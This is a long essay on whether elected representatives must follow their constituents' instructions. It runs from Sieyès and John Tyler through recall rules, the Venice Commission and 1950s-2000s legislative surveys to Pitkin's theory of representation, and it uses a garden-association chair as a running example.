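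Sieyès held that a *bailliage* chooses its deputy directly, but does so in the name of all the *bailliages*, so every deputy represents the whole nation. Voters in a *bailliage*, he argued, would not want the deputy they had just elected to follow a minority of them against the majority, so they should be even less willing to let a deputy of all France follow one *bailliage* against the nation. Like Hartley's objection, this argument applies to instructions from a district that opposes the nation, but not to an instruction that most districts share.

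For that case Sieyès argued instead that the national will does not exist until the deputies form it in the Assembly, so a deputy cannot find it in the *cahiers*. People meet, he said, to learn each other's opinions, change their own and arrive at a common result. Even in the strictest democracy, citizens do not settle their opinions at home the night before and carry them to the public square. If the *bailliages* had already formed the nation's will, France would need only "political couriers" to deliver the votes, not a permanent assembly.

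Sieyès's claim that the nation could speak only through its representatives is too strong. If it were true, nobody could ever show that the Assembly had defied the nation, even if every district in France had condemned a law. The chair could use the same reasoning to say that the association's will is whatever she signs. Deliberation may well improve what people want, but 70 households that have deliberated and voted have formed a will without her.

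Sieyès also had more practical reasons. Most citizens, he said, had neither the education nor the leisure to deal with legislation, and for the common good they chose people more capable of knowing the general interest. Five or six million active citizens, spread over 25,000 square leagues, could not assemble. He concluded that citizens who appoint representatives give up making the law themselves and have no particular will to impose. This conclusion does not follow from the distances alone, since citizens who cannot all meet can still vote in their own districts. Sieyès feared that such voting would break France into a federation of small democracies, which he compared to the United States.

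Sieyès said that constituents should have complete influence over the *person* of the deputy and could send him memoranda, advice and even instructions, but that they had no power over his vote. He agreed with Rousseau that law expresses a common will. Rousseau concluded that deputies could not make law, but Sieyès concluded that in a large country only deputies could make it.

The French constitution of 1791 adopted Sieyès's position. It said that representatives elected in a department represented the whole nation and that nobody could give them a mandate. The *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* cites this article as an early ban on mandates. The ban does not follow from the claim that representatives represent the whole nation, just as Burke's rejection of binding instructions does not follow from his appeal to the national interest.

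### Senators under instruction

In America the practice of instructing continued after the defeat of Tucker's amendment, with state legislatures giving the instructions. Two speakers had discussed such instructions in 1789. Livermore thought that an instruction from a state legislature would considerably influence a member of the House but would not bind him. Sedgwick replied that House members represented the people, and that the Senate was there to guard the states. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, so they had a better claim to instruct senators than House members.

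John Tyler, a senator for Virginia and later president, received such an instruction. In 1834 the Senate censured President Andrew Jackson by 26 votes to 20, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, in a dispute over his removal of government deposits from the Bank of the United States. Tyler voted for the censure. His letter of February 1836, in Georgia Historic Newspapers, recounts that Virginia's legislature later instructed its two senators to introduce and vote for a resolution to expunge the censure from the Senate's journal. *A Compilation of the Messages and Papers of the Presidents* records that Tyler refused, resigned and returned home on 29 February.

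The Constitution requires each house to keep a journal, and senators swear to support the Constitution. Tyler therefore believed that Virginia had instructed him to violate it. He wrote that obeying would be "deliberate perjury", for which he would deserve to stand in the pillory and lose both ears. A North Carolina newspaper printed the passage, and DigitalNC preserves it. Madison had asked in 1789 what a member should do if his constituents gave such an instruction, and Gerry had thought it hardly conceivable that they would. William Thomas raised a similar objection in the Illinois Senate, where he proposed a resolution that no later Senate could constitutionally "change, alter or mutilate" the journal.

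Tyler could have refused the instruction and kept his seat, because the Constitution gave state legislatures no power to recall a senator. By resigning, he kept his oath and let the legislature choose someone who would do as it wished. He also avoided the question that divided Madison and Stone, because he left before casting a disobedient vote. Likewise, a chair who could not in conscience refuse the buyer's offer could resign instead of signing.

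Tyler added, however, that not every difference of opinion between a representative and his constituents would require resignation, and that he had often differed from his own constituents during a long political life. If every disagreement forced a resignation, a legislature could remove any senator by instructing him to do something he had already declared wrong.

Virginia's politicians disagreed about the practice. The other senator, Benjamin Watkins Leigh, replied on 2 March 1836 that he could not comply, according to the catalogue entry for his *Communication of Benjamin Watkins Leigh, Esq*. Littleton Tazewell, the governor, declined to pass the instructions on to the senators. In July 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, then working for a Richmond magazine, wrote to ask Tazewell for his reasons so that the magazine could print them (*Edgar Allan Poe to Littleton W. Tazewell*).

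Constituents could also instruct their state legislators. In a document in FRASER, an online archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a Virginia legislator from Caroline County calls the right of instruction "sacred" and recalls promising to follow the public will on Leigh if someone fairly proved that a majority of lawful voters opposed him. Before leaving for Richmond, he asked for the instructions so that he could examine them. The man who had them allowed him only to look, so even a representative who wanted to obey could not be sure that they showed what his constituents wanted.

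The Seventeenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, transferred the election of senators from state legislatures to voters. A legislature could still tell a senator its views, but it could no longer claim to have elected him.

### The Paris Commune and recall

In France, the revolutionary assemblies of Paris briefly revived the imperative mandate in 1793. It returned with the Paris Commune, the revolutionary council that governed the city for some weeks in 1871. According to the Venice Commission, the council's delegates had to account to their electors, who could recall them if they departed from their original mandate. Karl Marx praised the arrangement as a mark of the workers' supremacy, and his praise made it central to communist thinking about institutions.

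An instruction tells a delegate what to do, while recall lets the electors remove a delegate without waiting for the next election. Sieyès's objection to mandates applies less easily to recall, because he had said that constituents should have complete influence over the person of the deputy. A recalled delegate's earlier votes can also stand, so outsiders need not check whether the electors authorized them. But a delegate who can lose the seat at any moment may follow the electors' passing moods as closely as if bound by instructions.

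Lenin issued a draft decree on the right of recall in November 1917, and other communist states later adopted the right. According to the Venice Commission, however, the party rather than the electors controlled the mandate, and electors in Soviet-type systems used recall only in Hungary, in 1989. The attempts there formally failed, but 18 deputies whom voters had challenged gave up their seats. The constitutions of China, Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea still provided for recall when the Commission reported in 2009, though nobody was using it. These cases show that a right of recall gives electors little power over a delegate if the party decides when they may use it. They do not refute Marx's argument for recall by workers, because workers did not control recall in these states.

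### Constitutional bans today

The Venice Commission's 2009 report also lists Andorra, Armenia, Croatia, Lithuania and Romania among the countries whose constitutions rule out the imperative mandate. Lithuania's Constitutional Court has held that voters may not recall a member of parliament and that a party may not restrict the member's freedom. Under such bans, a member's vote counts even if it goes against constituents' instructions, which is the result Madison expected.

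Germany's constitution has both systems. Voters elect the members of the Bundestag, who have a free mandate. Members of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, represent their state governments, which can recall them, and each state's votes count as a block. Burke said Parliament was not a congress of ambassadors, but the Bundesrat resembles one. This arrangement makes sense if the Bundesrat's purpose is to let state governments take part in federal legislation, so whether instructions suit an assembly depends partly on the assembly's purpose.

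The main dispute in recent decades has been about parties. Some countries unseat members who leave the party that nominated them. Supporters of such rules have a serious reason, since members who change sides can undo an election. In India, the Commission reports, 2,700 elected members changed parties between 1967 and 1973, overwhelmingly to the parties in power, and 212 of them became ministers. In Ukraine, about 60 per cent of members of parliament reportedly changed party at least once across two parliaments between 1998 and 2006, and a few changed parliamentary group some ten times. Ukraine's parliament responded in 2004 by amending the constitution so that a member who left the group of the party that had nominated him lost his seat, by decision of the party's highest body.

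People often called the Ukrainian rule an imperative mandate, but the Commission thought the name wrong because the party, not the voters, controls the member. It still opposed the rule, arguing that the party could overturn the voters' decision and that members could no longer follow their convictions and keep their seats. The Commission had some sympathy with the aim of stopping members from selling their seats to the highest bidder, but it concluded that the ban on imperative mandates and similar practices "must prevail as a cornerstone of European democratic constitutionalism". Its later *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* repeats these words.

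The Venice Commission has kept to this position, and in its *Joint Opinion on the Draft Laws* on Moldova's parliamentary elections it objected to attempts to make members of parliament removable. In 2003 Serbia's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that ended a member's mandate when he left his party, but the constitution of 2006 lets a deputy irrevocably place his seat at the party's disposal. A deputy who does so gives the party a way to remove him if he votes against it, even if his voters agree with him. The Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*, written with the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, again asks Serbia to repeal the clause.

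## What legislators said about their role, from the 1950s

Burke, Gerry and Sieyès argued about what a representative ought to do. In the 1950s, American political scientists began asking legislators how they saw their job, and then comparing the legislators' votes with opinion in their districts.

### The four-state interviews

Eulau and colleagues wanted to know whether Burke's choice between judgement and instructions described real legislators. They interviewed every member of New Jersey's legislature, 94 per cent in California and Ohio, and 91 per cent in Tennessee. The interviews averaged about two hours. Klein (1966) dates them to 1957 in *Political Partisanship in Four State Legislatures*.

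The interviewers let legislators describe the job in their own words. Eulau and colleagues broke each answer into separate statements and classified each statement by its explicit content. They identified a legislator's style from his statements about how he reached decisions, and generally identified his focus from his statements about the aims of the job. Some answers were too open-ended to classify, so the analysis covers fewer legislators than the interviews did.

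This method avoids suggesting answers to legislators, but it can misclassify them. A legislator who talked about following his conscience counted as a trustee. But Henry Cruger, who said at Bristol that he would feel bound by his electors' instructions, could also have described obeying them as a matter of conscience.

Eulau and colleagues found more trustees than delegates among the legislators, and classed some as politicos, who combined the trustee and delegate roles. Cooper and Richardson (2006), in *Institutions and Representational Roles in American State Legislatures*, list the project among several U.S. studies that found more trustees than delegates. Their own 2003 survey of 447 legislators in eight states had the same result.

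The politicos show that Burke's two types do not cover how legislators describe themselves, but not that he was wrong about what a member should do when he and his constituents disagree. A politico may obey the district on schools and overrule it on taxes, but on each vote he still does one or the other. The large number of trustees is weak evidence for Burke, since legislators have an obvious reason to favour a theory that leaves the decision to them.

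The conditions under which legislators were elected also affected their answers. Eulau and colleagues found that legislators from competitive districts and those from one-party districts differed in how much they focused on their district or the state. In Cooper and Richardson's survey, legislators were more likely to call themselves trustees if they faced term limits or shared a district with another member. A term limit gives a legislator less reason to please voters, but it is hard to see why it would change his duty to them.

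### Miller and Stokes on Congress

Miller and Stokes (1963), in *Constituency Influence in Congress*, measured how legislators voted and what their districts wanted, neither of which we can learn from a legislator's description of his job. Immediately after the 1958 congressional election, University of Michigan interviewers questioned the sitting member, his opponent if he had one, and a sample of constituents in each of 116 districts.

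Most constituents knew almost nothing about the bills before Congress, so Miller and Stokes compared the general outlooks of constituents and members in three fields: social welfare (including public housing and aid to education), foreign involvement (including foreign aid and sending troops abroad), and civil rights (including school desegregation and protecting Black Americans' right to vote). In each field they ranked districts by the average opinion of the constituents they interviewed. They ranked members once by their roll-call votes and again by the attitudes members revealed in confidential interviews. They also measured what each member believed his district thought.

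They then calculated how closely these rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that members ranked in exactly the same order as their districts, from most to least favourable. A correlation of 0 would mean that a district's opinion did not help predict its member's position.

| Field | District opinion and member's votes | District opinion and member's own attitude | District opinion and member's perception of it |
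|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Foreign involvement | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Miller and Stokes described two main paths by which district opinion can influence a member's vote. Voters may choose a member who shares their views, so that he does what they want by following his own convictions. Or a member may form an idea of what the district wants and vote that way to win re-election. Either path fails if the member's attitude or perception does not match the district's opinion, or if he votes for some other reason.

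Members mostly voted in line with their own attitudes and their perceptions of district opinion. Miller and Stokes used the two together to predict roll-call votes, with a correlation of 0.7 on social welfare, 0.6 on foreign involvement and 0.9 on civil rights. The weak link was between what the district thought and what the member believed. A member who tried to vote as his district wished on foreign aid would have relied on a belief that had little to do with his constituents' actual views.

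The paths also differed in importance from field to field. On civil rights, the path through the member's perception accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in votes that district opinion explained, even on the assumption least favourable to that path. Paths through the member's own attitude accounted for 28 per cent. On social welfare, the path through attitude counted for twice as much as the path through perception. These shares are valid only if Miller and Stokes were right about what caused what. A member may share his district's views simply because he grew up there, and they accepted that such agreement would not prove that voters controlled him.

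They concluded that members came closest to acting as delegates on civil rights. On social welfare, representation was closer to a system in which voters choose between national parties. On foreign affairs, members looked beyond their districts, as Burke recommended, but many relied on the President's judgement instead of their own. Hill, Jordan and Hurley, in *Representation in Congress*, likewise argue that delegate, trustee and party-led representation all occur in Congress.

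However, the path through perception differs somewhat from the delegate theory. Miller and Stokes were studying control, so they deliberately left out the member who obeys his district because he thinks he ought to, whether or not he needs the votes. That member and one who fears defeat both vote as they think the district wants, so researchers cannot use a correlation to tell them apart.

#### Fear of the voters

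Members believed that voters were watching them. More than four-fifths of those who had faced an opponent in 1958 said that their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Yet in contested districts fewer than one constituent in five had read or heard something about both candidates, and fewer than 2 per cent of constituents' comments about candidates concerned the three fields.

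Miller and Stokes thought members overestimated their visibility because the people who wrote letters and came to meetings were unusually well informed. But they also thought members had some reason to be careful, since a small change in the vote could unseat them and an opponent could make a little-known record famous. In Arkansas in 1958, Brooks Hays lost to a write-in candidate, Dale Alford, after voters came to see him as too moderate on civil rights. He had gained that reputation mainly by acting as an intermediary between the White House and the state's governor during the Little Rock school desegregation crisis. The interviewers questioned 23 people in his district, and all 13 who had voted had read or heard something about both men.

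Hays's defeat also shows why a close match between a district and its member is not necessarily a sign of good representation. Members followed their districts most closely on civil rights, where many southern voters wanted to keep Black Americans from voting or attending the same schools as white children. Burke had argued in 1780 that voters cannot commission a member to wrong or oppress anybody. If he was right, a southern member could have had a duty to defy his district, and doing so would have lowered the correlation.

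#### Objections to the measurements

Many researchers went back to the 1958 interviews, including Achen, Erikson and Weissberg (listed in Page, Shapiro and colleagues, 1984). One difficulty is that Miller and Stokes interviewed fewer than 2,000 constituents in 116 districts, or about 17 per district. A random sample of 17 people from an evenly divided district will show a lead of at least 11 to 6 for one side about one time in three.

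Such errors put districts in the wrong order and tend to push correlations towards zero. If half of the measured variation in district opinion were sampling error, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.3. Miller and Stokes gave more weight to districts with more interviews and checked their samples against the election returns. The Democratic share of the vote in their samples correlated at 0.93 with the actual share. They warned against reading too much into this figure, because districts differ greatly in how they vote, and sampling errors distort the results more on questions where districts are more alike. The result for foreign involvement may therefore partly reflect poor measurement. The result for civil rights is safer, since random error would more likely have hidden a connection than produced one so strong.

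Correlation itself would be a problem even with larger samples. Suppose 60, 70 and 80 per cent of voters in three districts want more welfare spending, and their members vote for it 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although each member usually votes against the majority of his district. Now suppose all three districts want more spending and all three members always vote for it. The agreement is complete, but the correlation cannot be calculated because the members' votes do not vary.

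Political scientists use "congruence" for agreement between a legislator's vote and the majority view in the district, and "responsiveness" for how strongly votes vary with constituents' opinion. The two need not be connected in theory, as Matsusaka points out in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (2025). Miller and Stokes called what they measured "congruence", but by these definitions it was responsiveness. Their rankings cannot show how many members voted against the majority of their constituents. Matsusaka measures this in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025) by matching roll calls with referendum returns.

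### Whether the declared role predicts votes

If the labels describe more than how legislators talk, self-declared delegates should follow their districts more closely than self-declared trustees. McCrone and Kuklinski (1979), in *The Delegate Theory of Representation*, found that legislators reflect their constituents' preferences on salient issues only if they think of themselves as delegates and their constituents give them consistent signals about what they want. If either condition is missing, the connection largely disappears.

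The second condition makes sense, because a delegate cannot follow a wish she cannot discover. If 70 households vote against selling the garden and their neighbours then stop the chair in the street to praise the buyer's offer, her belief that she should obey the people she represents gives her little guidance.

Holmberg (1989), in *Political Representation in Sweden*, found almost no connection between role and behaviour. His interviewers asked members of parliament how a member should vote when conscience conflicts with party, conscience with local constituents, or party with constituents. From the answers, he classed 51 per cent of members as putting party first, 34 per cent conscience and 15 per cent constituents. The three groups behaved much alike in roll calls and in their other parliamentary work, and Holmberg compared their declared roles to ceremonial robes. The small differences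 he found were mostly in the expected direction. Trustees broke with their party slightly more often, and delegates judged voters' opinions slightly more accurately.

The two results are compatible. Swedish members almost always voted with their party, so their votes left little variation for a role to explain. A study that averages over many votes can also miss the few conflicts in which a role makes a difference.

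Legislators' roles may show more clearly in work that parties leave to individual members. Cooper and Richardson found that self-declared delegates were much more likely than trustees to hold frequent office hours in their districts. They also cite a study of the British Parliament in which members' roles explained the time they spent in their constituencies better than party, length of service or size of majority did. Legislators who regularly hear their constituents' objections may still vote against their wishes.

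### When the party gives the orders

Most of the American work dealt with the relationship between one legislator and one district. Philip Converse and Roy Pierce, in *Political Representation in France* (1986), had to add the party. According to Andeweg and Thomassen, Converse and Pierce replaced the line from trustee to delegate with a triangle whose third corner was the loyal partisan, who follows the party. Most French deputies saw themselves as delegates of their party, while most voters wanted them to be delegates of their constituents.

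Andeweg and Thomassen object that the loyal partisan is only another kind of delegate, one who takes orders from a party instead of from voters. Such a member does decide the way a delegate does, but it matters a great deal to voters who gives the orders. Suppose the chair of the garden association belongs to a town-wide party that has told its members to approve every sale. If she signs because the party told her to, she is obeying the party rather than the 70 households. She isn't a trustee either, unless she has judged for herself that following the party serves the households best.

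Converse and Pierce also doubted that pure types exist. They expected few representatives to fall far outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale where 0 is a record that ignores the district's wishes entirely and 1 is a record that always follows perceived instructions. They did not present this range as a measurement. They took the connections they found between French deputies' roles and behaviour as a sign that the roles meant something, but Holmberg reports that these connections were often very weak.

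Where parties matter more than districts, it makes sense to compare the whole parliament with the whole electorate. Holmberg did this for Sweden, using 20 questions that interviewers asked members and voters in the same words in 1985. The shares of members and voters on each side of a question differed by an average of 15 percentage points, and on a third of the questions most members disagreed with most voters. He calculated that members chosen by lot would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing from voters by that much.

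Holmberg attributed much of the gap to the parties' efforts to lead opinion as well as follow it. Such a gap need not mean that members had betrayed their voters. A voter may know and dislike a party's tax policy but still vote for the party because of its other policies. Its members can then say that the voter accepted the whole programme, and the voter can reply that a single ballot gave no way to reject part of it.

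#### The Dutch alternative

The Netherlands has no electoral districts, so interviewers asked Dutch MPs whether they should vote according to the views of their party's voters or their own. Andeweg and Thomassen report that the share of trustees fell from 71 per cent in 1972 to 40 per cent in 2001. Delegates rose from 7 to 21 per cent, and politicos from 22 to 40 per cent. Even some MPs who chose an answer complained about the question, and one called it silly.

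Andeweg and Thomassen proposed to ask two other things. One is whether representation runs "from below", with politicians turning voters' views into policy, or "from above", with politicians seeking support for views of their own. The other is whether voters exercise control mainly before a term, by judging plans, or after it, by judging the record. Together the answers give four modes, which the garden association can illustrate:

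- Delegation (from below, in advance): the households already want to keep the garden, and elect a chair who promises to keep it.
- Responsiveness (from below, afterwards): the chair follows the households' changing mood because she wants them to re-elect her.
- Authorization (from above, in advance): a candidate proposes selling the garden, persuades the households and wins.
- Accountability (from above, afterwards): the chair sells because she expects the households to be glad of it later, and defends the sale at the next election.

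"Responsiveness" here means a way of controlling representatives, not a correlation between votes and opinion. Burke's appeal to what his constituents would think "five years hence" comes closest to accountability.

In 2001, 44 per cent of the Dutch MPs whom Andeweg and Thomassen could classify chose authorization and 19 per cent chose delegation. Among voters in 2003, the figures were 18 and 52 per cent. Most people in both groups thought plans more important than records, so they disagreed mainly about who should lead. Two-thirds of MPs favoured representation from above, but in three surveys between 76 and 85 per cent of voters favoured it from below.

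Members also had difficulty with the new questions, since 28 per cent would not choose between plans and records. Their answers were somewhat related to how they said they spent their time. Members in the responsiveness group reported spending about 19 hours a week with citizens and social organizations, compared with about 11 in the authorization group. Andeweg and Thomassen did not compare the four modes with members' votes.

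Their scheme is better than the old labels at describing politicians who lead opinion, but it does not settle what a representative should do when her voters object. Suppose the chair won her election on a plan to sell the garden, and 70 households later voted against the sale. She could appeal to authorization and the households could appeal to delegation, and both would be describing the relationship correctly, but at different times.

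Most of the Dutch voters said that politicians should turn citizens' views into policy, so a member could not simply assume that voters had elected him to overrule them. But they were answering a general question about politics. A voter who prefers representation from below may still want a member to break with public opinion over a particular danger or injustice, and nobody asked these voters about such a case.

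## Pitkin's answer, 1967

The Dutch members who complained about being asked to choose between delegate and trustee could have cited Hanna Pitkin. In *The Concept of Representation*, she had argued that theorists usually put the question in a way that makes a consistent answer impossible. She examined how people use the word "represent", rather than interviewing legislators or counting their votes, and worked out what a representative would have to do to count as one.

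Mathiowetz (2016), in *Hanna Fenichel Pitkin and the Dilemmas of Political Thinking*, explains that Pitkin relied on ordinary usage to keep political conflicts in view. Pitkin thought theorists often write as if they could end a conflict by defining its terms, which leaves the conflict in place and gives readers who disagree no way to raise their objections.

Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. On the formalistic view, the chair represents the households because they elected her and can dismiss her. On the descriptive view, she represents them to the extent that she resembles them, as Melancton Smith hoped legislators would. On the symbolic view, she represents them if they accept her as standing for them, much as a flag stands for a country. On the substantive view, she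 represents them by what she does on their behalf. The dispute over instructions concerns this last view, because a chair who is elected by her neighbours, resembles them and is accepted by them can still sell their garden.

### Jones at the conference

Pitkin rejected the tempting slogan that a representative should do whatever the represented would have done. Its meaning is unclear when the constituency is large. If the act is a vote, she remarked, the representative should presumably vote as most constituents would. But representatives also deliberate, bargain and make speeches, and she asked whether anyone could do those things as if he were several hundred thousand people. Matsusaka (2025) quotes her remark about voting with the majority to describe the delegate model that many empirical researchers seem to have in mind, though she made it while explaining the slogan she rejected.

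Pitkin rejected the idea that a representative should do what her principal would do, even when she has only one principal. In her example, Jones sends her to a financial conference because he is bad with figures. If Jones had to decide, he would look at the figures, despair, and probably choose wrongly. She plainly has no duty to do that for him. She must therefore do either what Jones would want or what seems best for him, so a representative faces the choice between wishes and welfare even with a single principal.

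The example shows that imitation is the wrong standard, but it is a poor guide to cases where the represented have given an instruction. Jones has not said what he wants, and he sent someone else because he could not make the decision himself, which both favour the use of judgement. Suppose he had told his representative that he would not put money into tobacco at any price. He does not need to be good at arithmetic to decide that, so his poor arithmetic would not excuse her if she bought tobacco shares because the returns were excellent. The 70 households are more like this second Jones, because they know whether they want a garden, even though some of them may be unable to follow the surveyor's calculations.

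### From explicit orders to complete independence

Pitkin set out a range of positions that people have held on instructions. The table applies them to the garden, starting with the strictest.

| What the representative may do | Before the households vote on the sale | After 70 households vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on explicit instructions | The chair takes no step towards a sale | She refuses to sign |
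| Use some discretion, but consult before doing anything new or controversial, then obey or resign | She asks the households about the offer | She refuses to sign, or resigns |
| Act as she thinks they would want until they instruct her, then obey | She signs if she thinks they would want the sale | She refuses to sign |
| Act as she thinks best, within her campaign promises | She signs if she thinks the sale best, unless she promised to keep the garden | The same |
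| Act as she thinks best, with no duty even to make promises | She signs if she thinks the sale best | The same |

Under the first three positions, the chair may not sign after the households have voted. The positions differ over what she may do while the households are silent, which is most of the time. John Tyler came close to the second position when he resigned from the Senate.

Both sides also bring in arguments about other matters. Supporters of instructions ask why a country elects its members by district if they are not supposed to act for the districts that chose them. Some add that the national interest is only the sum of the districts' interests. These arguments concern the focus of representation, and they do not settle even that, since a country might use districts simply because voters can get to know a local candidate. Pitkin thought the dispute had become mixed up with questions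 about the national interest, political parties and the difference between one principal and many. She set these aside to ask whether a representative must do what the represented want or be free to do what seems good for them.

### Why both sides are right

Pitkin begins with two people who are representatives in name only, if at all. One habitually does the opposite of what his constituents would do, and the other does nothing while his constituents act for themselves. A chair who sold the benches, the tools and finally the garden, each time against a vote, would be like the first. A chair who only carried the households' sealed ballots to the buyer would be close to the second.

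Harel and Malchai further support both judgements in *Vox Populi Vox Dei*, a paper on populism. A guardian who promotes a child's interests can ignore the child's views, and nobody describes the guardian as acting in the child's name. But people do think of a government as acting in its citizens' name, which is why American dissidents founded an organization called Not in Our Name in 2002. A chair who treats the households as her wards may look after them well, but she no longer represents them. At the other extreme, people expect leadership, courage and integrity from their representatives, and someone who merely carried out other people's will could not show any of these.

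Supporters of instructions are therefore right that the represented must in some sense act through the representative, and supporters of independence are right that the representative must really act. Anyone who makes either point a rule for every case describes a messenger or a guardian rather than a representative. This is why Pitkin thought that the usual question, which demands a choice between the two rules, has no consistent answer.

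Pitkin's argument works better against complete independence than against instructions. The man who does nothing has no work because his constituents are doing it, but a delegate under orders may have plenty. A chair ordered to refuse the sale might have to read the contract, notice a clause that commits the association to selling anyway, and persuade the buyer to waive it. Only the strictest position in the table, which treats any discretion as a fault, comes close to making the chair a messenger. The argument against independence is also limited, because it concerns habits. A chair who has followed the households' wishes for ten years and defies them once is still their representative, and the meaning of "representative" does not settle whether she was right to defy them.

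### The outer limits

Pitkin thought that the meaning of representation supplies a consistent view of a representative's duties, but that this view sets only outer limits. Within them, people can hold very different opinions about how a representative should act. Andeweg and Thomassen go further than she did when they conclude from her discussion that the controversy has no answer.

According to Pitkin, a writer's position within these limits correlates with the writer's "metapolitics", by which she meant ideas about the nature of political questions, how capable rulers are compared with the people they rule, and human nature and society. Burke, who on her reading believed in unattached interests, had little reason to ask the people of Bristol where their interest lay. Sieyès doubted that most citizens were fit to legislate and wanted deputies to be free of orders. Gerry, who valued what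 private citizens knew, supported a right to instruct representatives.

Similar differences could divide the neighbours around the garden. A neighbour who thinks whether to sell depends on the state of the wall will want the chair to listen to the surveyor. Another, who thinks it depends on whether people enjoy having a garden, will think there is nothing for an expert to find out. They could make some progress by arguing about this instead of about the word "representative", for instance by asking what the repairs would cost and how many households would be willing to pay.

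But how a person understands politics does not determine their view of instructions. Someone who agrees with John Page that the people have the right to decide can believe that the chair is wiser than all 100 households and still deny that she may overrule them.

### A duty to explain

In later chapters, Pitkin used these limits to define political representation as acting in the interest of the represented, "in a manner responsive to them". The representative uses her own judgement, but on behalf of people who can also judge and act for themselves. Her judgement may conflict with their wishes, though normally it should not. When it does, she needs a good reason that concerns their interest.

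Pitkin used "responsive" to mean constantly ready to respond, which differs from its meaning in studies of roll calls and in Andeweg and Thomassen's four modes. The represented need not have formed a wish about every question, but they must be able to form one, and the representative should normally fulfil the wishes they express. A chair who calls a plumber to a burst pipe at midnight without asking anyone can be responsive in this sense. Pitkin also thought that political representation requires institutions through which people can express their wishes and get a response. An association whose chair never called a meeting would lack such institutions, even if the chair was kind.

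Under the formula, the chair in the garden case should start from the households' vote and refuse to sign unless she has a good reason to defy it. In a passage that Harel and Malchai quote, Pitkin wrote that a representative must consider constituents' wishes particularly when they conflict with what he takes to be their interest, "because a reason for the discrepancy must be found". The chair therefore has to find out why 70 households want to keep a garden that she thinks they would be better off without. They may not have seen the surveyor's report. Or they may have seen it and know a builder who would repair the wall for half the price, in which case the chair is mistaken.

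Some reasons do not fit the wording of Pitkin's formula because they concern the interest of people other than those represented. If the chair supports a road across the garden only because the town needs it, she would have to show that the households share in the town's gain. Burke's refusal to persecute Catholics on Bristol's orders also fits the formula badly, because he refused for the Catholics' sake.

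If the chair still thinks the sale is best, she owes the households an explanation before she signs, since a garden is hard to buy back. If the buyer will wait a week, she can send them the surveyor's report and call another meeting. Burke met only part of this duty when he wrote to Bristol's merchants about Irish trade instead of going to meet them. A member can explain himself by letter, but if he stays away he is less likely to learn why his constituents disagree with him.

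The duty to explain does not decide the case. The 70 households might read the report, understand the chair's honest explanation and vote against the sale again. Whether she may then sign depends on whether her reason is a good one, which is what she and the households disagree about. Even a good explanation does not settle whether the buyer may rely on her signature.

### Interests and the word "normally"

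Pitkin's formula allows for a gap between what people want and what is good for them, so she needs a way to tell when the two differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never adequately explains how to identify constituents' objective interests. In places she implies that constituents should have some say in what their interests are, but she then moves on to the reasons representatives give for disobeying them.

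Pitkin's compromise fails if interests are only preferences, because the chair then never has a good reason to disobey the households. It also fails if interests have nothing to do with preferences, because the chair may then overrule the households whenever she is confident. Pitkin needs a view in between, such as that people are usually the best judges of their own good but are sometimes wrong. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much evidence the chair needs before she concludes that the households are wrong in a particular case.

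The objection matters less when the disagreement is about facts. Anyone can see without a theory of interests that a wall about to fall on a playground is bad for the families who use it, and the chair can tell households that did not know about the danger. The objection matters most when everyone agrees on the facts. If the wall is sound and the chair believes that money would do the households more good than flower beds, neither she nor they can use Pitkin's formula to show who is right.

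The word "normally" is also a problem. Pitkin writes in chapter 7, in a phrase Andeweg and Thomassen quote, that there must be "no serious persistent conflict" between the representative and the represented. This test is easier to apply to a whole record than to a single act. A chair might follow the households on 39 questions about benches, hedges and keys, then defy them on the fortieth by selling the garden. Her record of agreement would be almost perfect, although the households would have lost the garden. One could reply that a conflict over the whole garden is serious enough to count by itself, but then someone has to judge how serious each conflict is.

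Pitkin did not think a general rule could settle how to assess representatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that such assessments depend on the issue at hand and the political environment. Gurza Lavalle is harsher, arguing that her book lacks standards for evaluating representation and that its analysis contains inconsistencies.

Pitkin's refusal to give a rule is reasonable for someone analysing a concept, just as the meaning of "friend" does not settle whether to lend a particular friend money. The refusal is less helpful to a chair who must decide whether to sign. As Mathiowetz observes, circumstances often force people to take sides, and they then have to use their judgement. But Pitkin's formula gives the chair some guidance, because it requires her to justify departing from the households' vote without requiring them to justify the vote to her. If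 her reasons for departing from it are doubtful, she should refuse to sign.

### Reasons the represented could accept

Harel and Malchai propose a different test. They argue that to represent people is to decide from those people's perspective, and that a representative does this only if she could justify her decision to them on their own terms. On this view, someone who promotes people's interests against their convictions may be doing the right thing but is not representing them, even if she has taken their wishes into account.

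They illustrate the test with a representative called Alan and two supporters of capital punishment. Daniel supports it only because he thinks it deters crime. If Alan knows it does not, he represents Daniel by voting against it, since Daniel's own principles lead to that vote once someone corrects his mistake. Deborah supports capital punishment because she thinks it just. Alan may be certain she is wrong, but he cannot show this from anything she accepts, so he would not be representing her if he voted against capital punishment.

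Harel and Malchai reject the rule, which these two cases might suggest, that a representative may correct people's mistakes about facts but not about values. They give the example of Ben, an Orthodox Jew who believes that God commanded circumcision. Whether God did so is a question of fact. Yet Alan could not represent Ben by voting to regulate circumcision on the ground that the evidence for the command is poor, because Ben does not accept that religious commitments need evidence. They also deny that the strength of a belief decides the matter. Alan should act the same way as their representative even if Daniel feels passionately about deterrence and Ben has doubts about circumcision.

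In the garden case, the result depends on why the 70 households voted to keep the garden. Suppose 40 did so because they believe repairs would be cheap, and 30 because their children grew up in it. The chair can use the surveyor's report to justify the sale to the 40 on their own terms, but the 30 would keep the garden whatever the repairs cost. If the association's other 30 households want to sell, she could justify the sale to 70 of the 100. If only ten of the objectors care about the cost, she could justify it to 40. Harel and Malchai discuss only a single person with a clear view, so counting households extends the test.

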